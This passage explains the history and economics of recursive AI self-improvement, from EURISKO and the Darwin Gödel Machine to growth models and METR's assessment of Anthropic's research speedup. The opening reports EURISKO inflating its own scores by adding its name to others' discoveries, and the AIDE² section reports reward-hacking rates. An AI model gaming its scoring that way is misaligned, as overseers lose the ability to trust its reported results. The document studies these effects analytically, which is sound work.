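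EURISKO could also exploit its own scoring system. One new heuristic quickly rose to nearly the highest possible rating, and Lenat found that the heuristic was adding its own name to the list of discoverers of every valuable conjecture. Because heuristics had access to all of EURISKO's code, they could have got around any ordinary safeguard. Lenat therefore put a small part of the code where the rest of the program could not modify it.

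### Why EURISKO ran down

EURISKO did less well in established fields. In elementary mathematics, it ran for 500 hours and produced eleven valuable new heuristics, but no powerful ones specific to set theory or number theory. It could also edit the code that controlled its own operation, but these edits always caused bugs.

In 1983, Lenat thought the main difficulty was how the program represented its knowledge. Early heuristics were long blocks of code, and small changes nearly always broke them. When he divided each heuristic into many short labelled parts, cutting the average piece from 60 lines to three, a high proportion of the changes became useful. But the program also had to keep extending its vocabulary, because new heuristics kept requiring new kinds of parts, about one for every seven heuristics.

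Four years later, Lenat had a different explanation. In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987), he and Edward Feigenbaum wrote that the program was ultimately limited by how little knowledge it started with, not by computing time or the need for new representations. It was like a campfire too small and too far from the trees to start a major blaze. In *When Will Machines Learn?* (1989), Lenat added that even the largest learning programs knew only a tiny fraction of what a six-year-old knows. He had begun entering everyday knowledge by hand into a new system, CYC, which he expected to learn mostly on its own from about 1994.

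Neither paper reports an experiment in which EURISKO got further with more knowledge, so the diagnosis was an informed guess. Large language models now allow a rough test of it. Lenat and Feigenbaum estimated that about a million entries would cover what people know. Today's models have learned from far more text than that, and they can write working code. If EURISKO failed because it lacked knowledge and programming skill, a self-improving program built around one of these models should get further.

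### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In 2007, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a "Gödel machine", a theoretical program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove the change will help. Such proofs are impossible to find for most real programs. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced proof with testing. Their program is a coding agent, software that lets a language model read files, run commands and edit code. The agent can edit its own software but not the model inside it.

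The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. Each round then had four steps.

1. A selection rule picked a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. A language model examined the parent's test results and proposed a new feature.
3. The parent added the feature to its own code, which created a new agent.
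4. The new agent attempted a set of programming tasks, and joined the archive if it could still edit code.

The first agent solved 20 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench, which uses real problems from software projects. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 percent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. Improvements included viewing part of a file instead of all of it, and making several attempts at a task and having a model choose the best. The archive mattered because two of the best agent's ancestors had scored worse than their own parents.

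Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested whether better agents were also better at making improvements by running a version in which the original agent did all the editing. Its gains came early and soon tapered off, while the full system kept improving. This is some of the best evidence that a program's gains can feed back into its ability to improve itself. But the model and the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive never changed. The run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and ended at its planned 80 rounds, so it does not show where the gains would have stopped.

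### Two loops that improved the training of models

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, works on programs other than itself. Google's Gemini models propose changes to a piece of code, an automatic test scores the results, and the best versions become starting points for more changes. Engineers choose the problem and the test. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide up the large matrix multiplications used in training Gemini, which made that operation 23 percent faster and cut total training time by 1 percent.

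AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, so speeding up Gemini's training is a form of self-improvement, but the feedback is weak. If each new model cut training time by another 1 percent, it would take 69 models to halve it. Faster training also does not make a model more intelligent unless the developer uses the saved computing time for a larger model or more experiments. AlphaEvolve is a useful example because it improved the training process itself, which the Darwin Gödel Machine did not change.

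In March 2026, Karpathy released a simple automated research loop. A coding agent edits the program that trains a small language model, trains the model for five minutes and keeps the change if the model predicts unseen text better. In about two days, the agent tried about 700 changes and found about twenty that helped. Together they cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, by 11 percent, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

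The agent in Karpathy's loop ran on a large commercial model, so improving the small model did not improve the agent. The loop would become recursive if a company used the agent's discoveries to train the next large model. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists Karpathy's experiments among several minor examples of partly automated AI research. Srikanth and colleagues argue that systems of this kind, including AlphaEvolve, make their products more efficient but not the research process that produces them.

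### The strongest results of late 2026

Srikanth and colleagues at Weco AI built AIDE² to make the research process itself more efficient. In its inner loop, a research agent tries to improve code for tasks such as training a model. In its outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's code, and a new version replaces the old one only if it scores higher. Every version gets the same budget, so a higher score means better research per dollar. The outer loop scores versions on test data that the research agent never sees, which makes it harder to raise a score by exploiting the test.

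In the eight-day run, AIDE² tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven. Its score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 of the agent that Weco's engineers had built. The final version also matched or beat the engineers' agent on four outside benchmarks, including one in weather forecasting, a field not covered by the tasks used to select that version. Reward hacking (raising a score without doing the intended work), which a person had to catch in EURISKO, became less common. Its rate on a separate set of tasks fell from 55 to 32 percent, although no one had made reducing it a goal.

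The run shows repeated improvement but no acceleration. AIDE² accepted rewrites at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, so after the first two, each took 8 to 22 attempts. Weco's engineers had built the agent in the outer loop, and it stayed the same throughout. When Srikanth and colleagues put one of the improved agents in that role, it also found improvements, but the results were too noisy to show whether it was better at this than the original.

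Other systems have changed their model as well as the software around it. In *RSI-Env*, a system first scored 82 percent on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, then reached 85 percent by improving its surrounding software. The updated system then wrote 48 training examples and trained its model on them, which raised the score to 88 percent. Two equal gains are too few to establish a trend, and in the study's other experiments, gains on the target test sometimes came with losses elsewhere.

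Huxiu's *递归自我改进* ("Recursive Self-Improvement", 2026), a Chinese review of the field, describes an experiment called Self-Rewriting that went further. A model with 27 billion weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, edited those weights directly. It improved for eight rounds in a row and gained 6.6 percentage points on unseen mathematics problems. The method either had no effect on smaller models or damaged them, so a model may need a certain level of ability before this kind of loop can start.

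### Tools, models and the search for improvements

The "self" in self-improvement can refer to different parts of a system. One is the model, and another is the software around it, often called a harness, which includes its tools, memory and instructions. A third is the improver, the term *What Improves, Who Drives It* uses for the process that proposes changes, tests them and selects which to keep. The table shows which of these parts each system changed.

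| System | Harness | Model | Improver |
|---|---|---|---|
| EURISKO | Changed its heuristics | Had none | Gained some rules for making rules, but edits to its control code failed |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Changed | Fixed | Agents got better at editing, but the selection rules were fixed |
| AlphaEvolve | Fixed | Trained 1 percent faster | Largely fixed |
| Karpathy's loop | Fixed | Improved a separate, small model | Fixed |
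| AIDE² | Changed | Fixed | Fixed during the run |
| RSI-Env | Changed | Changed | The updated system trained the new model |

Improving the harness or the model can raise a system's scores without making it better at finding the next improvement. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) proposes a direct test of that ability. Each new system passes if it can make a comparable further improvement with less work than the previous system needed, or a larger one with the same resources. A series of systems counts as recursive self-improvement only if it keeps passing. The Darwin Gödel Machine's comparison with a frozen editor suggests that its agents passed at first. AIDE² has not clearly passed, although its improved agents are much better at ordinary research tasks.

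In the Hyperagents system, the part that writes the modifications can also be modified. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) points out that this makes evaluation harder, because the current best agent may not have the best descendants. The Huxley–Gödel Machine, a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, addresses this by scoring an agent on its descendants' performance instead of its own.

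### Whether the gains run out

The plateaus may occur because each system can find and fix only a limited number of faults. Jiang Zhang and colleagues see this pattern in most current self-improvement loops. When a language model criticizes and revises its own answers, for example, the gains level off after a few rounds, and without an outside check the revisions can make the answers worse. AIDE² partly fits this explanation, since improvements were harder to find after the first few steps.

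The other explanation is that the loops ran out of improvements to the harness while the model, which produces most of the reasoning, stayed the same. If so, a better model should allow further gains. Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested this by replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The first agent's score hardly changed, going from 20 percent to 19, but the best agent's rose from 50 percent to 59.5. The newer model helped only with the better harness, so a system that improves both might gain more than the separate results suggest.

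In a 2026 comparison, according to Huxiu, the Darwin Gödel Machine's method raised an agent's score from 60 to 86.7 percent on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of tasks. The plateau near 50 percent in 2025 was evidently not a limit of the method. However, the tasks and starting agents differed, so it is unclear how much of the difference in scores came from better models.

EURISKO is a problem for the second explanation because it could edit nearly all of its own code and still stopped making progress. Access to the main part of a system is not enough if the system cannot make good changes to it. Current models have the broad knowledge and programming skill that EURISKO lacked, but their weights, like EURISKO's early heuristics, form a huge block without labelled parts, in which most random changes do harm. RSI-Env avoided this difficulty by writing training examples, and Self-Rewriting shows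 that direct edits can sometimes work.

The plateaus of the Darwin Gödel Machine and AIDE² are weak evidence that self-improvement in general stops producing gains, because both systems left their models unchanged. But the loops that do change a model have lasted at most eight rounds in these examples, too few to show that their gains would continue. Each round would also take much longer if it required training a large model from scratch.

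Testing is another obstacle. Huxiu cites a study in which checking the proposed changes made up between 75 and 94 percent of the cost of self-improvement. Even if thinking of improvements were free, each round would cost only 6 to 25 percent less. To speed up much more, a loop also needs cheaper or fewer tests.

Human researchers have already made self-improvement faster by designing better improvers. In the comparison on SWE-bench Pro, the Huxley–Gödel Machine scored 88.3 percent in a little over a third of the time the Darwin Gödel Machine took. ELITE, a system from November 2026 that combines the best parts of several new versions without first running each on the tasks, scored 85.6 percent in about a ninth of the time.

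## Whether AI software research pays back enough to keep accelerating

The self-improving programs of 2025 and 2026 ran for days or weeks, too briefly to show whether each gain would keep leading to another. Economists have tried to answer that question with longer records. They treat AI research as an industry that turns labour and computing power into better software, and ask what would happen if AI supplied the labour. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) treats each improvement in AI as an addition to the research workforce. The resulting loop could in principle run on existing chips, without waiting for new factories.

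### A condition on two exponents

Most recent models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here A is the efficiency of the software, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant. The exponent λ determines how much faster progress gets when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. λ is usually lower, because researchers duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate. If λ is 0.6, doubling their number speeds up progress by only 52 percent.

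The exponent β describes how much harder progress becomes as knowledge accumulates. With the same labour, each doubling of A divides the percentage growth rate by 2^β. If β is 0.4, the growth rate falls by about a quarter with every doubling. Whenever β is positive, a human workforce of constant size therefore makes slower and slower progress.

AI labour changes this because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many artificial researchers on the same chips. If AI does all the research on a fixed amount of computing power C, then L = C × A, and the equation becomes

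dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

This has the same form as the standard growth equation, with 1 + λ − β as the exponent. Growth accelerates only if λ is greater than β, so the extra researchers must more than offset the extra difficulty. Each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before.

Suppose the first doubling takes six months. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, each doubling takes 87 percent as long as the last. Ten doublings, which make the software about a thousand times as efficient, take 2.9 years, and in the equation efficiency becomes infinite after 3.9 years. If β is 0.8 instead, each doubling takes 15 percent longer than the last, and ten take about 10 years. With the same β, a constant human workforce that started at the same speed would need 172 years for ten doublings, so AI labour makes progress much faster even when each doubling takes longer than the last.

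The slowing case also assumes that the stock of chips never grows. If the stock does grow, the extra computing power can offset the rising difficulty. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.8, software growth would settle at a steady rate, with three doublings of efficiency for every doubling of computing power. If the condition isn't met, software alone can't produce an explosion, but progress could still be much faster than today's.

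In this model, A measures efficiency, not intelligence. Better software is equivalent to more copies of the same researcher, so *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the result a "labour explosion" and treats it as a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that this equivalence is implausible for research, because it implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Its alternative model separates efficiency from capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. If AI cannot do some essential task, more copies of it will not help. But if it learns to do new tasks as it improves, counting only copies understates the feedback.

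### Estimates from past software research

Historical records rarely allow anyone to measure λ and β separately, but they can reveal the ratio λ/β. Suppose efficiency has grown at a steady percentage rate while research effort has also grown. The extra effort must then have just offset the rising difficulty, so λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of efficiency. The ratio λ/β is therefore the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. If efficiency doubles every year and effort doubles every two years, the ratio is 2. A fully automated software loop accelerates if the ratio is above 1. (Many papers call this ratio r, but it is not the exponent r of the standard growth equation.)

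The table lists estimates from Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, with figures for the whole US economy for comparison.

| Field | Measure of progress | Measure of effort | Estimate of λ/β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, a chess program | Computing time saved | Tests of proposed changes | 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15 |
| Computer vision | Efficiency of training | Authors of papers | Median above 1, very uncertain |
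| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | Amount of practice saved | Authors of papers | Median above 1, very uncertain |
| Logic solvers and linear programming | Efficiency of the software | Authors of papers | Medians above 1, very uncertain |
| United States economy | Productivity | Research effort | 0.25 to 0.32 |

The chess engine Stockfish has the best data because its developers estimate how many Elo points each update adds and publish their test records. Epoch AI converted the Elo gains into equivalent gains in computing time. Its central estimate of the returns to research is slightly below 1, the threshold for acceleration, but only by about one standard error.

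If λ is 0.6 and the first doubling takes six months, the central estimate implies that ten doublings take about seven and a half years, but values within two standard errors of it imply anything from about four years to more than forty. Chess programming may also be a poor guide to research on language models, which depends much more on large experiments.

For each of the other software fields, Epoch AI had only a single average growth rate, so the results depend heavily on its starting assumptions. The measures also don't quite match the theory, which depends on how much compute software needs to run, because that determines how many artificial researchers the chips can support. The data on computer vision instead measure how much compute is needed for training. Still, all the estimates of returns to software research are well above those for the whole economy, so software may be one of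 the fields where returns to research are highest.

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill review estimates for vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They find a substantial probability that the ratio is above 1 in each field, but consider the data weak and the standard model wrong in important ways. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used a similar ratio in a 2025 report for the research organisation Forethought. Cunningham and colleagues note that Eth and Davidson's estimates, like Epoch AI's, imply that progress would not accelerate without some added feedback, such as AI labour.

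The record of language models gives a ratio of about 1 if algorithmic efficiency (the inverse of the training compute needed for a given ability) and research effort both triple every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume. Other published estimates of efficiency growth range from 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold a year for the whole process of building a model. If effort still tripled each year, those estimates would give ratios from 0.4 to 2.1. Effort may now be growing faster than that, which would lower the ratio unless efficiency growth also sped up. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months.

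### Loops through chips and the wider economy

If returns to software research are too low for acceleration, better chips and higher spending might make up the difference. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which better AI raises output, some of the extra output pays for more computing power, and discoveries in one field help others. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together overcome diminishing returns.

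*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary for general readers, puts the threshold for explosive growth at automating just 13 percent of tasks in every sector. Automating 8 percent would double the long-run growth rate. Tasks in hardware research matter about ten times as much as tasks in making final goods, because hardware research has had much weaker diminishing returns. The research effort needed for each doubling has risen even for chips, but the doublings have been very frequent. In one simulation with full automation of software research and 5 percent automation elsewhere, output becomes infinite within six years.

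These results assume that plentiful output from automated tasks can always make up for scarce output from tasks that humans still do. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption rules out bottlenecks, which they consider important. They also acknowledge that an economy just past the threshold might take many decades to reach infinite output. However, they find that bottlenecks would not prevent explosive growth if AI took over new tasks fast enough. The 13 percent figure is best read as the requirement under favourable conditions.

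Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gives the software loop about a 50 percent chance of sustaining acceleration by itself, the loop of improving chip technology 65 percent, and the loop of producing more chips 80 percent. These probabilities are rough judgements. The two chip loops have better odds but are slower, because they require companies to design chips, build factories and find electricity.

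### Can more thinking replace experiments?

The software model with L = C × A assumes that research needs only labour. But AI researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and more efficient software might not supply it. How much this matters depends on whether labour and computing power are substitutes or complements.

Two inputs are substitutes if plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other, as gas can replace electricity for heating. They are complements if each is of little use without the other, like left and right shoes. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements. The table shows how much research effort grows if computing power for experiments stays the same and both inputs start out equally important.

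| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (substitutes) | 4.3 times the effort | 30 | 266 |
| 1 (borderline) | 3.2 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.5 (complements) | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.00 |

In the bottom row, even an infinite number of researchers could only double the effort. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out how this affects the condition on λ and β. If the inputs are substitutes, λ still only has to exceed β. In the borderline case, λ multiplied by labour's weight in research has to exceed β. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, labour's weight would have to exceed two-thirds. If the inputs are complements, acceleration would require β to be negative, so that discoveries get easier as knowledge grows. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, because human researchers alone could then produce an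 intelligence explosion.

More researchers could design experiments more carefully, choose the most promising ones and run them on small models. But they would eventually have to test their ideas at full size, because results from small models don't always hold for large ones.

Whitfill and Wu tried to determine whether research compute and staff are substitutes, using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They compared the ratio of research compute to staff with the ratio of wages to the price of compute. If labs buy much more compute per employee when it gets cheaper, the two are probably substitutes. They estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, well above the threshold of 1 for substitutes.

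Whitfill and Wu then replaced the raw amount of compute with the number of experiments a lab could run at close to the size of its largest models, because useful experiments may have to grow as leading models do. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would make labour and experiments perfect complements.

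The answers differ because the price of compute fell while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose. Labs spent a growing share of their budgets on compute throughout. If compute is the input, that share grew as the input got cheaper, which suggests that labs used compute in place of labour. If experiments are the input, the share grew as they got more expensive, which suggests that labs could not do without them. More efficient algorithms would not relieve this shortage of experiments, because they make the experiments and the frontier models cheaper in the same proportion.

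The data are not enough to choose between the two definitions. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one-third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate for the same company and year, in which 90 percent of research and development compute went to experiments and only 10 percent to final training runs. The categories may not match exactly, but that is a ratio of research to training compute of nine to one, far from the assumed one to three. A constant error in the ratio would not bias the elasticity, but a change in the ratio over the decade could.

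The method also assumes that each lab buys the cheapest mix of staff and compute. A lab that cannot hire people fast enough, or that gets chips through a partnership, might spend heavily on compute even when that is not the cheapest mix. Whitfill and Wu point out that if the version with raw compute were correct, adding the size of training runs to the analysis should not have changed the result, yet it did. This slightly favours the view that staff and compute are complements, but it is weak evidence that a shortage of compute would stop an explosion.

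An experiment inside a lab would be more informative. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. A cheaper version would vary the amount of AI labour, and the cheapest option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers or twice the compute. The extent to which compute limits progress would depend largely on how well results from small models carry over to large ones. If researchers can learn as much from an experiment a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand times as many with the same compute. A single improvement of this kind gives a one-time boost, so AI would have to keep getting better at using small experiments to remove the compute bottleneck permanently.

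### The slowest part of the work

Experiments are one case of a more general limit, which the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones brought into the study of AI and growth. If AI makes nine-tenths of a research process instantaneous and the last tenth takes as long as before, the whole process becomes only ten times as fast. A tenfold speedup of the nine-tenths makes the whole about 5.3 times as fast, and a hundredfold speedup makes it about 9.2 times as fast, so speeding up the automated part further adds little.

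If AI automated half of the remaining tenth of tasks, the limit would rise to twentyfold. According to Benjamin Jones (2025), the gain in any field depends on the share of research tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. For an explosion, AI would have to keep taking over the slow tasks as well as getting faster at those it already does.

Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar problem within the software itself. Suppose a training process has two necessary parts that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Reducing that part's use to zero would double the efficiency of the whole process, and then progress would stall. A part can also have little room for improvement. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. The researchers expect AI to help most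 with parts that are easy to check, such as making models run faster, and less with the basic design of models. The result could be a "growth spurt" that temporarily meets the condition for acceleration.

Software improvements may also be worth little without larger training runs. Gundlach and others, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, found that algorithmic progress has been faster for frontier models than for small ones. In the extreme case, the size of the training run limits how much any algorithm can help, so capability stagnates if runs stop growing. Another possible explanation for the finding is that researchers found methods that suit large runs because companies kept making runs larger. If computing power stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that don't need larger runs.

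Training time limits the loop even if compute is plentiful. In the accelerating example, with λ − β at 0.2, the sixth doubling takes three months and the tenth takes about seven weeks. Suppose improvements reach the artificial researchers only through a new model that takes three months to train. The researchers then run on the old model in the meantime, so the later doublings cannot speed up research as quickly as the equation assumes. Eth and Davidson considered systems that also shorten their own training, but did not suggest that this could continue indefinitely. Better tools and more efficient ways of running an existing model would still spread faster, since they need no new training run.

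### The least-known link

Cunningham and colleagues break the whole loop into three links. Growth in AI capabilities sustains its own acceleration if the product of the following quantities is greater than 1:

1. the return to research, which is the ratio λ/β with experiments and computing power included in research effort
2. the response of research effort to more capable AI
3. the response of AI capability to more efficient algorithms

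They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. For the return to research, they use the value of 1 from the language model record. For the last link, they use historical data in which each doubling of training compute goes with a gain of about 4.5 points on the index. If better algorithms work like extra compute, doubling efficiency also adds about 4.5 points. To keep the loop going, those points must at least double research effort, so each point must raise it by about 15 percent.

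There is almost no direct evidence about that link. Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate using the 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. In early 2025, estimates of AI's effect on engineering speed varied and showed no clear benefit. In 2026, surveyed Anthropic staff reported a fourfold speedup. Even if that figure were correct, it would be only 9 percent per point, and meeting the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold speedup.

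That comparison is uncertain in both directions. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, the highest estimate, the return to research would be 2.1 instead of 1, and the threshold would fall to about 7 percent, below the 9 percent estimate. But the speedup the staff report is probably too high, and speeding up their own work doesn't speed up research equally, because research also needs experiments. If the true speedup were twofold, the gain per point would be only 4 percent.

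Cunningham and colleagues also describe a way to use spending to calculate the missing link, by multiplying the share of the research budget that goes to running AI researchers by a figure for how much one index point is worth compared with running more copies. Older studies estimate that figure at between 0.15 and 0.3. At those values, a lab would have to spend between half and all of its research budget on running AI researchers to reach the threshold. No lab has published its share. The method also assumes that labs divide their budgets efficiently, and the studies predate today's agents.

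The missing number probably varies. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. An average since early 2025 could therefore be below the threshold even if the recent value is above it. Two of the co-authors, writing for METR, concluded that the evidence for a bottleneck was not overwhelming and that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. A direct test would give randomly chosen researchers a more capable model and measure how much more research they complete.

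A self-sustaining loop might still improve only some abilities. AI could become far better at programming and at finding more efficient algorithms, where results are easy to check, without improving much at work that depends on scarce data or on judgement that is hard to measure. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. It would meet their condition for algorithms but might fall well short of superintelligence.

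### Fast progress without self-amplification

A company can speed up its AI progress by hiring more people or buying more chips, so a rising growth rate would not by itself show that self-improvement had become self-sustaining. Acceleration that depended on spending would end when the spending stopped growing. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, by Mikhail Burtsev, distinguishes self-sustaining acceleration from this kind with a measure like the reproduction number of an epidemic. The measure shows whether a small extra improvement today leads to a larger or smaller one in the next development cycle.

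The reproduction number is the productivity gain that reaches later research, divided by the productivity lost because research gets harder. Suppose a small improvement in AI could raise research productivity by 6 percent, but testing and other delays waste half of that gain. If the same improvement makes further progress 4 percent harder, the number is 0.75, and the effect dies out over successive cycles. If better testing preserved 80 percent of the gain, the number would be 1.2 and the effect would grow, even though the AI was no more capable.

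In Burtsev's basic model, doubling the human staff or the budget speeds up the gains and the rise in difficulty equally, so progress is faster but the reproduction number stays the same. Progress can therefore be fast even when the number is below 1. A number just above 1 can be hard to notice at first, because the extra growth starts out small.

Burtsev simulated several strengths of feedback, with one threshold for broad human-level competence and a higher one for superintelligence.

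| Strength of feedback | Reproduction number above 1? | Years to human level | Further years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 24 | 72 |
| 0.5 | Never | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | For a time, ending before human level | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | For longer | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | While passing both thresholds | 4.5 | 0.45 |

The dates depend on assumed values and are not forecasts. They do show that a feedback loop can matter without ever amplifying itself, since even the weakest feedback in the simulations brings superintelligence forward by 22 years. In every simulation that passes the critical point, rising difficulty eventually pushes the number below 1 again, though a new scientific approach could start another episode.

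The length of a development cycle limits how fast such an episode can go. However much research a lab does, each cycle can multiply the effect of an improvement by at most the reproduction number. If that number is 1.5, the effect can grow at most 2.25-fold in a year with six-month cycles, but up to 130-fold with monthly cycles. Training time therefore matters even after the loop becomes self-amplifying.

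Improvements also spread between companies through publications, shared tools and staff who change jobs. Suppose each of two labs has a reproduction number of 0.7 by itself, and passes on enough progress to add 0.4 to the other's. Neither lab could sustain the loop alone, but the pair would have a reproduction number of 1.1. Measurements from a single company could therefore show a loop too weak to sustain itself even though the industry as a whole had passed the critical point.

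## How much AI sped up Anthropic's research in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published figures in 2026 on how much AI helps its own staff. In November, METR estimated how much faster the company's models were improving. The two measure different steps in the self-improvement loop. Staff can write far more code without producing better models any sooner, and models can improve faster just because a company hired more people.

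### Anthropic's own figures

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic considers the figure conservative because its tracking misses some of Claude's lines. But the figure measures only lines of code, and engineers still set the goals and review the results.

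By the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic calls this figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, estimated how much research output might rise if researchers produced eight times as much code. Suppose they used to spend half their time coding, AI speeds up only that half, and each new line is as useful as an old one. In the simplest economic model, a researcher's output then rises by a factor of 2.83, the square root of eight. The result hardly changes if coding is a poor substitute for other work. Researchers then spend less of their time coding, so AI must have made each hour of coding about 23 times as productive to produce eight times the code, and output rises by a factor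 of 2.75. If coding is a good substitute, they code nearly all day at about four times the old speed, and output rises by a factor of 3.07.

The estimate's weak point is that it assumes the lines are equally useful. In a trial METR ran in 2025, programmers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. Kwa corrects for this and for AI helping most with unimportant code, which lowers the estimate to about 2. Staff may also write tools that nobody would have written by hand. Kwa settles on a factor of about 2.5. Research as a whole speeds up less, since it also needs computing power. By one formula Kwa cites, researchers who are 2.83 times as productive make research 1.77 times as fast. That fits Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI's effect was "well short of" doubling the pace of its research.

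Anthropic's staff gave a higher figure. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on its research teams, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with the model Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic expected the true gain to be somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets the claim strictly to mean that the company would do equally well without AI if its technical staff worked four times as many hours, including in meetings. Redwood Research considers this equivalence very unlikely.

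Surveys like this have a poor record. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey and found it weak evidence, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them about 20 percent slower. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush et al., 2026) describes an attempt to measure the effect again with newer tools. More developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. This probably made the measured speedup too low, because the developers who benefit most from AI have become the hardest to study.

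Anthropic also gives each new model the same task of making the code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so Anthropic warns against treating it as a speedup of real training. Comparing models is more useful, though the task represents only work with a goal and a score set in advance.

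Choosing what to try next is harder to score. Anthropic picked 129 moments in real work sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. It showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had done better. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51 percent of the time and Claude Mythos Preview won 64 percent. These cases favored the models because the researcher's choice had left room for improvement. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20 percent of the time. If good and bad choices were equally common, a model that won 64 percent of the time against bad choices and 20 percent against good ones would win 42 percent overall.

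In one experiment, Claude agents ran a whole project on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97 percent of the performance gap between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000 of computing. Two human researchers closed 23 percent in about a week. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

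### What METR could see and what it could publish

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, who held about fifteen interviews and examined data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. According to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it free use of their models. Anthropic gave METR scores for unreleased models. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR did not ask to try those models itself.

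Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's published report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed information and whether the findings depended on it. METR writes that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the details could speed up other developers. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR adds that much of it had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

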